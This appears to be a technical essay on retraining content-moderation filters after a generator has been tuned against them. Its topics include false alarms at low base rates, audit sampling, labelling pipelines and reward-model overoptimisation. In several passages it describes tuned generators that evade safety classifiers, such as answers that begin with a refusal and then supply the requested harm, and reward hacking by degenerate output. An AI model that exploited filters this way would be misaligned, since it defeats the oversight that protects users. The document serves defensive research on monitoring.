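Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured how well a classifier's scores matched human judgement before and after attempts to reduce toxic output. Their system was older and simpler than a chatbot with a moderation filter. The generator was a 1.4-billion-parameter model that continued passages of web text, and the scores came from Perspective API, a toxicity classifier for online comments made by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. They tried three methods, alone and in combination:

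- Filtering the training data. They removed documents that Perspective scored above a cut-off and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest cut-off, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
- Filtering the output. A separate classifier, built on the language model BERT, scored up to four candidate continuations. The system returned the first one with a score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified.
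- Steering. A small classifier read the model's internal state during generation and pushed it away from predicted toxicity. This method is called PPLM.

The first of these resembles discarding flagged fine-tuning examples, and the second selects among outputs much as reward training with a small $\beta$ would, though none of them is reward training.

With all three combined, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a non-toxic prompt scored above 0.5 on Perspective fell from 44% to 1%.

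Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 texts per setting. They deliberately included extra high-scoring texts, which a random sample would seldom have contained, and corrected for this when computing averages. Average toxicity also fell by human judgement, and settings with lower average Perspective scores mostly had lower average human ratings.

The high scores had become much less reliable, however. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the interventions got stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of these continuations were false alarms. One model with both kinds of filtering produced a passage praising a Belgian-style ale, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass lessons, which scored 0.95.

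Perspective's ranking of texts within the top range also got worse. Among continuations scoring above 0.75, the rank correlation between Perspective and the human ratings fell from 0.65 to 0.13 for toxic prompts after the strictest training-data filter. For non-toxic prompts, it fell from -0.11 to -0.33.

These numbers come from few texts. The sampling plan reserved only 15% of each set of 300 for the highest score band, and the setting that combined all three methods yielded only three texts in that band. The correlation over the whole range of scores also didn't fall in every setting. It dropped from 0.49 to 0.30 with the strictest training-data filter, but stayed at 0.49 with all three methods combined and rose to 0.59 with steering alone. The evidence for more false alarms among high scores is good, but it doesn't show that every kind of detoxification ruins the ranking.

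Part of the effect comes from how the methods select texts. The BERT classifier had usually approved a continuation before Perspective scored it, so the two classifiers often disagreed about the texts that still scored above 0.75. That disagreement makes a mistake by Perspective more likely than it would be in unfiltered text.

A lower base rate may explain much of the rest. Welbl and colleagues describe Perspective's score as a calibrated probability of toxicity. But according to Jigsaw's documentation, cited in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in such a set. The same score means a 53% chance if 11% of texts are toxic, and a 16% chance if 2% are. For prompts taken from tweets in African-American English, the human raters found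 toxicity rates of roughly 11% before the strictest training-data filter and 2% after it, though both rates are uncertain because there were only 100 texts per setting. Most high-scoring texts could therefore become false alarms even if Perspective treated toxic and non-toxic texts exactly as before. This is the benign possibility in the bottom row of the worked example.

The false alarms weren't spread evenly over topics. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the original model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that Perspective flagged with a score above 0.5. After the strictest training-data filter, it appeared in 30.2% of flagged continuations. Flagged text had become rarer overall, and flagged text without the word had declined much faster than flagged text with it, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that the model used the word more. One researcher read 50 of the flagged continuations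 and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text on the same subjects. Welbl and colleagues found that the strictest filter raised loss, a measure of prediction error, by 7% on the documents that Perspective scored as least toxic and by 34% on those it scored as most toxic. Loss rose more on text about women than about men, more on text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans, and more on African-American English than on the white-aligned English used for comparison. In a moderation loop, a generator with this weakness would probably write fewer of the harmless texts that could correct the next filter's bias.

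### The end of Perspective API

Nobody will be able to repeat these measurements with Perspective after December 31, 2026, its last day of service according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no help with migration. Even before the shutdown, a later researcher couldn't be sure of getting the same scores, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public log of changes, as Hartmann and colleagues report. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Anyone comparing a filter's results before and after tuning therefore has to keep a frozen copy of the filter, or changes in the filter will look like changes in the generator.

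Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. Hartmann and colleagues mainly object that researchers came to depend on a tool they didn't control. They argue that the harm was greater where Perspective was used for both filtering and evaluation. If it wrongly removes a kind of text from the training data, evaluating the resulting model with it can't reveal the mistake.

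People still use Perspective as the only measure of toxicity. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) reports that steering GPT-2, a small model from 2019, away from toxic text raised its safety rate on a standard benchmark from about 96% to 100%. A text counted as safe if Perspective scored it below 0.5. At 100%, no flagged text remains for checking Perspective's precision, and the rate gives no information about toxic text that scored below 0.5.

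### How high agreement can hide low precision

An automated judge's rate of agreement with people is not enough to validate it, though researchers often report that rate in its defence. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides enough numbers to show why. Knowledge editing changes selected parameters in a model, here to stop it complying with a harmful request. The team tested edited versions of Qwen2-7B on 100 attacks, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the filter. They had used the filter's counts of unsafe answers, along with counts of repetitive ones, to choose the learning rate and the number of editing steps. Two people also labelled the outputs and settled their disagreements by discussion.

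Before the model was edited with a method called DINM, people counted 88 unsafe answers and the filter counted 84. Afterwards, people counted 3 and the filter 7. Agreement was 96% both times, or four disagreements per 100 answers. Before editing, all four disagreements must have been unsafe answers that the filter missed, so its precision was 100%. After editing, the filter must have flagged all three unsafe answers and four safe ones, so its precision was 3 out of 7, or 43%.

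The same arithmetic works for other parts of the human check, including some with a weaker editing method, FT-M:

| Model tested | Unsafe, by people | Unsafe, by filter | Agreement | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, English | 88 | 84 | 96% | 100% |
| FT-M, Chinese | 82 | 82 | 96% | 98% |
| FT-M, English | 29 | 31 | 98% | 94% |
| DINM, Chinese | 3 | 5 | 98% | 60% |
| DINM, English | 3 | 7 | 96% | 43% |
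| DINM, edited in English, tested in Chinese | 2 | 3 | 97% | 33% |

Agreement barely changes, while precision falls as fewer violations remain to be found. There is no sign here that the filter got worse at judging individual texts. It made a few mistakes per hundred texts throughout, and those mistakes affect precision more when there are only three real violations. The low percentages are very rough, since 3 out of 7 is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 10% to 82%. Two other comparisons in the study include combinations of figures that are impossible for 100 texts, so the counts may also contain small errors.

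The general rule is simple. If the filter and the human labels agree on a share $A$ of all texts, then false alarms can make up at most $1-A$ of them. If the filter flags a share $q$, it follows that

$$\text{precision}\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-A}{q}$$

Agreement of 96% guarantees a precision of at least 95% when the filter flags 84% of texts, but only 43% when it flags 7%. It guarantees nothing about precision when the filter flags 4% or fewer. Agreement can even rise while precision falls sharply. In the worked example, tuning removes 95% of caught violations but only half of the false alarms, so agreement rises from 97.6% to 98.6% while precision falls from 70% to 19%.

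Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is more informative. For the English DINM test, it falls from 0.83 to 0.58. But kappa still depends on the mix of texts in the audit. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models safer, reports 90.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.81 on 500 outputs. The automated judge correctly flagged 183 unsafe outputs, missed 3 and raised 43 false alarms, for a precision of 81%. However, 37% of the 500 outputs were unsafe. At the same error rates, the judge's precision would be 13% on text that was 2% unsafe.

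Error rates also change with the text. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 11% for Llama Guard 4 on Meta's internal test set. At that rate, the filter should flag about 11% of even a perfectly safe model's answers. Yet with the same filter as judge, the paper reports an unsafe rate of only 0.67% for a model that had some of its parameters removed to make it safer. The filter's false-positive rate must therefore be far lower on that model's answers than on Meta's test set, possibly because plain refusals are easy to recognise. A developer can't rely on published error rates to calculate the filter's precision at a new base rate.

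A model can also get a low score without its safety training having worked as intended. Dong and colleagues found that strong editing made several other models repeat a word endlessly, and the filter classified this output as safe.

### Changes in style, and what recalibration can repair

So far, tuning has changed the mix of texts, while the filter has treated each kind much as it did before. Tuning can also change how the generator phrases a violation, which alters the ratio $h_1/h_0$ itself. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested common safety judges on the same dataset with changes such as a different output style, and the share of harmful texts that a judge missed rose by as much as 24 percentage points. The researchers changed the style themselves, whereas a tuned generator may find such a style because it earns more reward. This looks like what happened when Lee and colleagues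 trained against WildGuard, and answers that began with a refusal and then supplied what the user wanted became more common.

Comparisons between existing models suggest the same problem. Like Llama Guard, seven of the eight other filters that Liu and colleagues tested had their lowest F1 on answers from Llama 2, though there were only 69 such answers and the rarity of violations may again explain part of the result. The researchers also suggest that filters trained on answers from many models work better on answers from unfamiliar models than filters trained on answers from a single model.

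Switching to a different filter may not restore the separation. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), one automated judge flagged answers to harmful requests, and people labelled thousands of the flagged answers. Other judges told the harmful ones from the harmless ones little better than chance. That study selected texts that were flagged, whereas tuning selects texts that pass, but in both cases texts that are hard for one filter to classify tend to be hard for others too.

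Recalibrating a filter takes less work than training a new one, but it can correct only the probability assigned to each score. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the filter's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Across nine filters judging answers to jailbreak prompts, Liu and colleagues found that it reduced the average calibration error from 20.3% to 17.1%, though for one filter, MD-Judge, the error rose from 12.9% to 17.2%. Temperature scaling doesn't change how the filter ranks texts, and neither does any other adjustment that turns higher scores into higher probabilities. The AUROC depends only on that ranking, so it stays the same.

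Recalibration is enough if only the base rate is out of date. If violations have declined more than false alarms, recalibration can correct the estimated chance that a flagged text is a violation to 19%, but it can't separate the 22.5 violations from the 95 false alarms. It also can't find the 50 violations that score like harmless text.

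## Gathering and labelling new examples once the model passes the filter

To find the violations that a filter misses, someone has to label texts that passed. But labels are easiest to get for flagged texts, because reviewers often check those anyway to correct false alarms. If a developer retrains only on those labels, the training data leaves out the missed violations. If the developer also adds the texts that passed and assumes they are all harmless, the missed violations are mislabelled, and the new filter may learn to pass them too.

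### Looking only where the filter points

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the same problem in software that decides where police officers patrol. The crimes officers discover become the software's next training data, but officers discover crimes only where the software has sent them.

Their model is an urn with balls of two colours, one for each of two regions, A and B. Each day the software draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching region and puts the ball back. The officer discovers a crime with probability $\lambda_A$ or $\lambda_B$, depending on the region, and each discovery adds another ball of that region's colour. If a share $p$ of the balls belongs to A, the chance that the next new ball does too is

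$$\frac{p\,\lambda_A}{p\,\lambda_A+(1-p)\,\lambda_B}$$

The correct value is $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$, which doesn't depend on $p$. When the two crime rates are equal, the share of A balls settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. When the rates are 10% and 11%, nearly all patrols eventually go to the region with the 11% rate. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, one region should have received 57% of the patrols but ended up with all of them.

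In moderation, the regions are kinds of text and the patrols are reviews. The comparison is too pessimistic in one way, because the urn only keeps counts, while a filter trained on the violations it caught may learn to recognise similar ones it missed. It is also too optimistic, because a region with any balls left in the urn still has some chance of a visit, but if reviewers see only flagged texts, they will never see a text that scores below the threshold.

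Reports from the public can help. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, giving equal weight to crimes that residents report would send about 60% of patrols to the Oakland region that should get 57%, if residents report crimes at the true rate in both regions. Chatbot users probably won't report harmful answers at the true rate, since someone who asked for one has little reason to complain. At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and how much violating content people saw.

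Ensign and colleagues fix this by discarding discoveries in proportion to how often officers visit each area. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. The chances of adding an A ball and a B ball become $p(1-p)\lambda_A$ and $p(1-p)\lambda_B$, which are in the correct ratio of $\lambda_A$ to $\lambda_B$. Weighting each discovery by the inverse of the chance of a visit has the same effect without discarding data.

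### Random audits and what they cost

For a filter, the equivalent is to give every passed text a known, non-zero chance of review. If text $i$ has a chance $\pi_i$ of review, and $y_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, an unbiased estimate of the total number of violations is

$$\hat V=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{reviewed}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

If reviewers check every flagged text and one in fifty of the unflagged ones, each violation they find among the unflagged texts counts as fifty when estimating the total. Survey statisticians call this method the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A developer can use the same weights in training so that the labelled sample represents everything the generator writes, but a wrong label on an unflagged text then also counts fifty times.

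Random review is an expensive way to collect violations. These are the numbers of labels needed, on average, to find 200 of them among passed texts in the worked example from the previous section:

| Generator | Violations among passed texts | Random labels for 200 violations |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.53% | 37,000 |
| After tuning removes 95% of everything flagged | 0.50% | 40,000 |
| After tuning removes 95% of all violations | 0.026% | 780,000 |

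Before tuning, finding 200 violations among the *flagged* texts takes fewer than 300 labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* that people at TikTok take 35 to 80 seconds to label a short video. At that speed, 37,000 labels would take 360 to 830 hours, though chatbot answers may be quicker or slower to judge. The last row describes the best generator, though it again looks worst.

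Measuring recall takes much less reviewing than collecting training examples, so an audit far too small to retrain on can still show that recall has collapsed. Suppose reviewers check all the flagged texts and 3,000 random passed ones. Before tuning, they would typically find 16 violations among the passed texts, which puts recall between 85% and 94%. After tuning removes 95% of everything flagged, they would still find about 15 among the passed texts, but so few caught violations would remain that recall would be between 21% and 45%.

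A second filter can reduce the labelling needed to find training examples, provided that it only selects texts for people to label. WildGuard caught nearly half of the harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. If a second filter flagged 200 of the passed texts in the worked example, including half of the 50 missed violations, one in eight flagged texts would be a violation, and finding 200 violations would take 1,600 labels instead of 40,000. The developer would still need to audit random samples of the remaining texts, since nothing else would reveal the violations that both filters miss.

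*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes another targeted search, on the social network Bluesky. The researchers computed numerical representations of 40 million posts and looked for unflagged posts close in meaning to those Bluesky had already moderated. This should work well for finding variations on known violations, but it is less likely to find a kind that nobody has caught before.

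### Sampling by score at Pinterest

Pinterest's system combines targeted and random sampling, and had run daily for over a year when Dobi and colleagues described it. It estimates *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to violating content:

$$\theta=\frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

$C_j$ is the number of views of item $j$, and $Y_j$ is 1 if the item breaks the policy. The chance of sampling an item is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score from Pinterest's enforcement models, plus a small constant that gives every item some chance. A separate language model then labels the sampled items using the written policy. The estimate divides each item's contribution by its chance of being sampled, so the score affects which items get labels but not what the labels are.

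Compared with sampling by views alone, using the score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, depending on the policy area. The size of this gain follows from a simple rule. If views are unrelated to scores and the chance of selection is proportional to the score, the share of violations in the sample increases by a factor of

$$\frac{\text{mean score of violations}}{\text{mean score of all items}}$$

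In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, violations scored 0.8 on average and harmless items 0.2, so the share of violations in the sample should rise fourfold. It rose from 0.5% to 1.9%.

Score-based sampling could lose most of its advantage over random sampling when the generator has been tuned to pass the classifier. If the violations that remain score 0.03 on average and all texts average 0.02, score-based sampling finds only 1.5 times as many violations as random sampling. If the violations score lower than typical harmless text, it finds fewer than random sampling does. Dobi and colleagues simulated a milder version of this by making the scores less informative. In the most severe case, violations fell from 1.9% to 0.8% of the sample and the confidence interval widened by 63%, but the estimates were still right on average.

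Favouring high scores more strongly can make the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues sampled in proportion to the fourth power of the score, the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as when they used the plain score. Low-scoring violations almost never entered the sample, and any that did had an enormous weight.

The labels also have to be very accurate, because harmless texts vastly outnumber violations. If the labeller recognises a share $r$ of violations and wrongly marks a share $f$ of harmless texts as violations, the measured rate is

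$$\theta_{\text{measured}}=r\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta)$$

If 0.53% of the passed texts are violations, a labeller that catches $r=90\%$ of violations and wrongly marks $f=1\%$ of harmless texts will mark 1.5% of the texts as violations, and two-thirds of those will be harmless. A filter trained on these labels would learn to block good answers. Solving the formula for $\theta$ corrects the estimated violation rate but doesn't show which labels are wrong. For training, it makes sense to have people recheck every text marked as a violation, which would be only about 550 texts out of 37,000.

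### OpenAI's 2022 pipeline

Markov and colleagues, whose 2022 filter appeared earlier, had to find rare violations in OpenAI's production traffic. They began with a large random sample, masked personal information and scored each text with the latest filter. They then chose texts for labelling in three ways:

- at random, to keep part of the data representative of real traffic
- from texts that scored above a threshold in some category
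- from texts that scored close to 0.5, where the filter was least certain.

They pooled these selections and adjusted the mix so that large groups of similar traffic didn't crowd out small ones. Using the current model to help choose examples is called *active learning*.

To test it, Markov and colleagues trained a filter on 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds of retraining. In each round they scored 500,000 production texts, labelled about 2,000 and added them to the training data. They did this once with active learning and once with purely random selection:

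| Category | Share of randomly selected texts | Share of texts selected by active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |

At these rates, finding 200 examples of violence would require labelling about 42,000 randomly chosen texts, but only 2,000 chosen by active learning. The filter also improved more in every category when it trained on the actively selected texts.

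However, two of the three selection methods rely on the filter's own scores. They work well when many violations score high or near 0.5, but tuning removes violations from those ranges. If the remaining violations score close to zero, only the random part of the sample can be expected to find them, and a developer who shrinks that part because it finds so few will miss them.

OpenAI's quality checks had a similar gap. For each category, auditors reviewed ten texts that annotators had labelled as violations and ten that the filter had scored above 50%. Markov and colleagues preferred this to measuring agreement on random labels, which is uninformative when violations are rare. But neither group includes violations that the annotator labelled harmless and the filter scored low, so the audit would overstate how many violations the annotators recognised.

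They also searched for mislabelled training examples by splitting the data in half, training a model on each half and using it to score the other. They sampled the examples where the model disagreed with the label, and if more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the disagreements. This should find isolated mistakes, but if annotators have consistently mislabelled one kind of text, both models will learn the mistake and agree with the labels.

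For categories with too few real examples, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI used the company's language model GPT-3 to write new ones, which people then labelled. They also wrote templates to correct particular false alarms. An earlier filter had classified the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, so they generated pairs of sentences that made the same negative claim about a group of people and about an object such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples of this kind raised the area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 for a filter trained without labelled production data.

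In another experiment, adding synthetic examples made the filter worse. There were twice as many of them as hand-labelled examples, and their labels came from the prompts used to generate them rather than from a person.

### Meta's Reinforcement Integrity Optimizer

*Training AI to detect hate speech in the real world* (2020), by Facebook (now Meta), describes a different approach to choosing examples. Its Reinforcement Integrity Optimizer (RIO) measured how well the whole system had protected people from seeing hate speech on the live platform, and used that result as the reward for improving the classifier. Before this, engineers had usually trained a hate-speech classifier on a fixed dataset, while a separate system decided whether to delete a post, show it to fewer people or send it for review.

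The part that Facebook had deployed by November 2020 was a data sampler, which estimated how much each possible training example would help. Engineers were still working on the rest of the design:

1. Engineers define which model settings and features the system may vary.
2. A reinforcement-learning controller proposes ways to sample data and build the model.
3. A simulator of Facebook's enforcement and ranking systems predicts how each proposal would do on the live platform.

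Facebook gave no performance figures, so it's hard to tell how much the sampler helped.

The idea is appealing for the moderation loop because it gives priority to violations that many people see. But it depends on an accurate count of those violations. If the count included only hate speech that the classifier had detected, a classifier that missed more would appear to protect people better. Random audits like Pinterest's would avoid this problem.

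### Human reviewers

Labels from people who apply the written policy without seeing the filter's score come closest to being independent, but they can be unreliable. Iyer (2024), in *Transcript*, records a talk by Dave Willner, an early member of Facebook's moderation team who later led trust and safety at OpenAI. Willner recalled asking twelve Facebook employees, each with a year's experience of the work, to decide separately which images they would report as child sexual abuse material. They agreed only about 40% of the time. This is a recollection, not a published experiment, and Willner was by then developing AI models to do the same job. But Chen and colleagues also found that TikTok's human labels for sexually suggestive videos had an F1 of only 0.73.

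According to Willner, reviewers can't keep a long policy in mind while making a thousand decisions a day, so they learn a rough version and keep applying it after the rules change. TikTok often updates its labelling guidelines monthly, and each time it has to retrain its annotators before they can produce new labels.

The old filter can still affect human labels. A reviewer who sees its decision first may lean towards agreeing with it, especially on borderline texts. Annotators may also have learned the policy from examples the old filter selected, which would leave them with little practice on the kinds of violation it misses.

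### Models that read the policy

A language model can instead read the policy each time it labels a text. In OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), policy experts write the rules and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 labels the same examples from the written rules, without seeing the experts' answers. The experts then look at the disagreements, ask GPT-4 for its reasoning and clarify the policy where it is ambiguous. They repeat this until they are satisfied, and can then use GPT-4's labels to train a smaller, cheaper filter.

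OpenAI says this cuts the time a policy change takes from months to hours. This also makes it practical to relabel old training data under the new rules.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, used labels from a model to train a 9-billion-parameter filter that takes any written policy as input. The labels came from SafetyKit, a moderation tool based on GPT-4:

1. They wrote a policy and had another language model rephrase it without changing its meaning.
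2. SafetyKit labelled the same texts under both wordings.
3. People reviewed only the texts on which the two sets of labels differed, and used them to correct labels and clarify the policy.
4. They repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

They also wrote stricter and looser versions of each policy, so the same text could violate one version and be harmless under another. The filter then couldn't do well just by learning what harmful text usually looks like.

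This method finds ambiguous rules efficiently, but it can't find mistakes that GPT-4 makes under both wordings. Most of the test labels came from the same process as CoPE's training labels, so its F1 of 91% on hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, partly measures agreement with that process. On Ethos, an outside hate-speech benchmark, both models scored 84%.

A model can also be far better at avoiding false alarms than at finding violations. On Chakrabarti and colleagues' harassment test, everything GPT-4o marked as a violation was one, but it found only 17% of the violations. If it were used to label texts that passed the filter, it would add the other 83% to the training data as harmless.

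How the old filter was built determines whether a model's labels are independent of it. If the filter learned from GPT-4's labels, using GPT-4 to label the new examples will probably repeat many of the same mistakes. The labeller should also not be a model that helped reward the generator, because tuning will have favoured violations that model fails to recognise. Even two outside judges can disagree a great deal about what violations remain, as they did in the Qwen Team's experiment.

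### Dividing the work between models and people

TikTok's production system shows how companies now combine these sources. Large models label videos offline, and their labels train the smaller filters that run on the platform. One kind of labeller was trained on 1 to 5 million human-labelled videos for each type of violation. A newer kind is an agent that checks a video against short sections of the guidelines and can look up earlier examples or zoom in on part of a frame.

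The system accepts a model's label without review if the predicted probability of a violation is very high or very low. A person reviews everything in between, and a second person decides if the first disagrees with the model. Chen and colleagues estimate that this reduces human labelling by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for misleading promotions, with labels at least as good as those from people alone.

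The labelling model's confident misses are again the weak point. If it gives a violation a very low probability, the video enters the training data as harmless, usually without anyone looking at it. TikTok rechecks a sample of automatically accepted labels, at the same rate as it rechecks human labels. But if one in 200 accepted labels is a missed violation, checking 1,000 of them will find only about five.

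TikTok's labelling models may also miss many of the same videos as its filters, since the two are technically similar and both can learn from human-labelled videos. With thresholds set so that half the flagged videos were violations, the first kind of labeller found 33% of the sexually suggestive videos and the deployed filter found 31%. Chen and colleagues considered adding a second model to the vote in place of a person, but it usually gave the same label as the first.

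TikTok also uses labels it has corrected on appeal for training. These corrections mostly fix false alarms, because a creator whose violation passed the filter has no reason to appeal.

*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that classifies new content by letting similar past cases vote. Moderators label the first cases, and two people independently review a random 10% of them. After that, the system logs new cases as it operates, and moderators audit a sample before a batch joins the library. If the sample agrees well enough with the recorded labels, the unaudited cases join with the labels they already have. Those are inherited labels, and the audit is a weak safeguard for rare violations. A batch in which 0.5% of the cases are missed violations would still show 99.5% agreement. (What happens when a developer keeps training on such labels is the subject of a later section.)

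### Examples written from the rules

A developer can also have a model write violations instead of searching for them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built filters this way to stop Anthropic's Claude models from giving out information about chemical weapons and similar threats. They started from a "constitution", a list of harmful kinds of content, such as "acquiring restricted chemicals", and harmless kinds, such as "explaining high-school chemistry".

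Sharma and colleagues had a model without safety training write requests for each category, and then both harmful and harmless answers to them. They used another model to remove accidental refusals. They then multiplied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They also included ordinary harmless conversations from outside contractors, not from real users.

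Adding the text that the model wrote from the harmless rules improved the filters' robustness by over 40%, compared with using only the general pool of harmless text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a filter for user prompts, uses the same idea. Its developers fixed the rules before generating any data, then used them to create harmless examples that share the subject and vocabulary of harmful prompts but have a different purpose.

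Examples near the boundary are also the easiest to mislabel. Sharma and colleagues had a model invent new attacks to train one version of their filter. They left this data out when training the next version because its supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the harmful categories.

In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues also reduced false alarms by finding harmless topics that one version of the filter blocked too often, adding them to the constitution and retraining. The same method could work for missed violations, but the developer must first find out what the filter misses. False alarms are easier to find because blocked users notice them.

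The main advantage of rule-based examples is that the tuned generator doesn't determine which violations they contain. A developer can produce thousands of examples of a violation that the generator now writes once in 10,000 answers. But the examples may not resemble what the generator writes, so a filter could learn to recognise blunt, complete instructions for something dangerous and still pass the generator's more evasive version. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), suggests that training data closer to real traffic could improve its filters.

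Cunningham and colleagues trained most of their filters on labels that came with the synthetic text. For one small filter, which reads the internal activity of the model it protects, they replaced those labels with scores inherited from a larger filter. Performance was similar either way. This is weak evidence that inherited labels are safe in a moderation loop, because the generator hadn't been trained to exploit the larger filter's mistakes.

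A developer cleaning synthetic data might also discard examples that the old filter classifies differently from their intended label. Some of these will be badly written, but others will be useful for correcting the filter, so people should review a sample before discarding them. Automatically removing refusals has a similar risk, because it could delete answers that begin with a refusal and then provide what the user asked for.

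## Retraining the filter: which data to keep and where to restart

Once the new labels are ready, a developer still has four decisions to make before the next filter goes live:

- Data: train on the newest round only, on all rounds pooled, or on a fixed-size sample from every round.
- Weights: start the new filter from its original pretrained weights, or continue training the old filter.
- Number of filters: use the new filter alone, or combine it with earlier ones.
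- Generator: tune the reference model against the new filter, or continue from the generator tuned against the old one.

The best measurements of how to choose which data to keep and where to restart come from reward models, which score how good an answer is rather than whether it breaks a policy. The results only partly apply to moderation, mainly because violations are rare.

### How a filter forgets

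A neural network trained on new data often gets worse at what it learned earlier, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. A moderation loop makes this likely because a model tuned to pass the old filter stops producing the violations that filter caught, so the next training set lacks them.

In the invented example from the first section, tuning cut the violations that the filter caught from 80 to 5 per 10,000 outputs and left all 20 that it missed. Suppose the developer has correct labels for 10,000 outputs from before tuning and 10,000 from after:

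| Training data for the next filter | Violations of the caught kind | Violations of the missed kind |
|---|---|---|
| Newest round only (10,000 texts) | 5 | 20 |
| Both rounds pooled (20,000 texts) | 85 | 40 |
| Random half of each round (10,000 texts) | about 43 | 20 |

A filter trained only on the newest round gets just five examples of the violations its predecessor was best at catching. The generator avoids those violations only because the old filter penalised them. If the developer now tunes the reference model against the new filter, the 80 violations will return at the start of training, and the new filter may not penalise them. The loop could then alternate between two kinds of violation, fixing one while bringing back the other.

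*MSSR* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models in stages, lists the usual remedies for forgetting earlier training. Developers can penalise changes to important parameters, train the new network to imitate the old one, reserve separate parts of the network for new material, or mix old training examples into the new data (replay). *MSSR* favours replay for large models because it changes only the data. Imitating the old network is particularly risky in a moderation loop, since the new filter would also learn to miss what the old one missed.

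Pooling is replay with nothing left out. A fixed-size sample contains the same proportion of each round, but the number of old examples shrinks. After $k$ rounds of $n$ texts each, it holds only $n/k$ texts from any one round. If the first round contained 200 examples of a rare violation, about 50 remain in the sample after four rounds and 20 after ten. Pooling keeps all 200, at the price of more computing. Over $k$ rounds, the successive filters train on

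$$n+2n+\dots+kn=\frac{n\,k(k+1)}{2}$$

texts instead of $nk$, or 2.5 times as many after four rounds. The labelling bill is the same either way, so discarding old labels saves only the cheaper part of the work. A developer who must cap the size of the training set can keep every violation and discard harmless texts, as long as the threshold is adjusted afterwards.

Developers can also generate new examples that resemble the old ones. For the language model in *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), the developers combined part of the original training data with new text from the unmodified model. A moderation developer could similarly sample from the reference model, which still writes the violations that the tuned model no longer produces.

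### Reward models and overoptimisation

A reward model usually learns from preference pairs labelled by people. It gives each answer a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores so that

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(B)-r(A)}}$$

matches people's choices. The developer then tunes a generator to earn high scores, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As with a moderation filter, tuning moves the generator's text away from the text on which the reward model learned.

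*Overoptimisation* means training so hard on an imperfect score that the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it by replacing human judges with a "gold" reward model. They used the gold model's labels to train a weaker proxy, tuned the generator against the proxy, and could check every output against the gold score. They measured how far tuning had gone by the generator's KL divergence from its starting point. Adding a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score the generator reached at a given divergence.

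For a moderation filter, overoptimisation would mean flagging less and less while missing more violations. Lee and colleagues' automated labels suggested this happened in their runs with a 0/1 reward.

### Refreshing reward models at Anthropic and Meta

Two large projects made retraining reward models on the tuned generator's outputs well known. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They tuned a generator against one reward model and scored its outputs with the other. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for tuning gave higher scores. More generally, their reward models became less reliable and less well calibrated at high scores, which they attributed to a lack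 of training data there.

They collected that data from the tuned generators. About once a week for roughly five weeks, they had paid workers compare answers from their newest generators. They mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, then trained new reward models and generators. Since tuning makes a model's outputs less varied, they often had workers talk to several versions at once.

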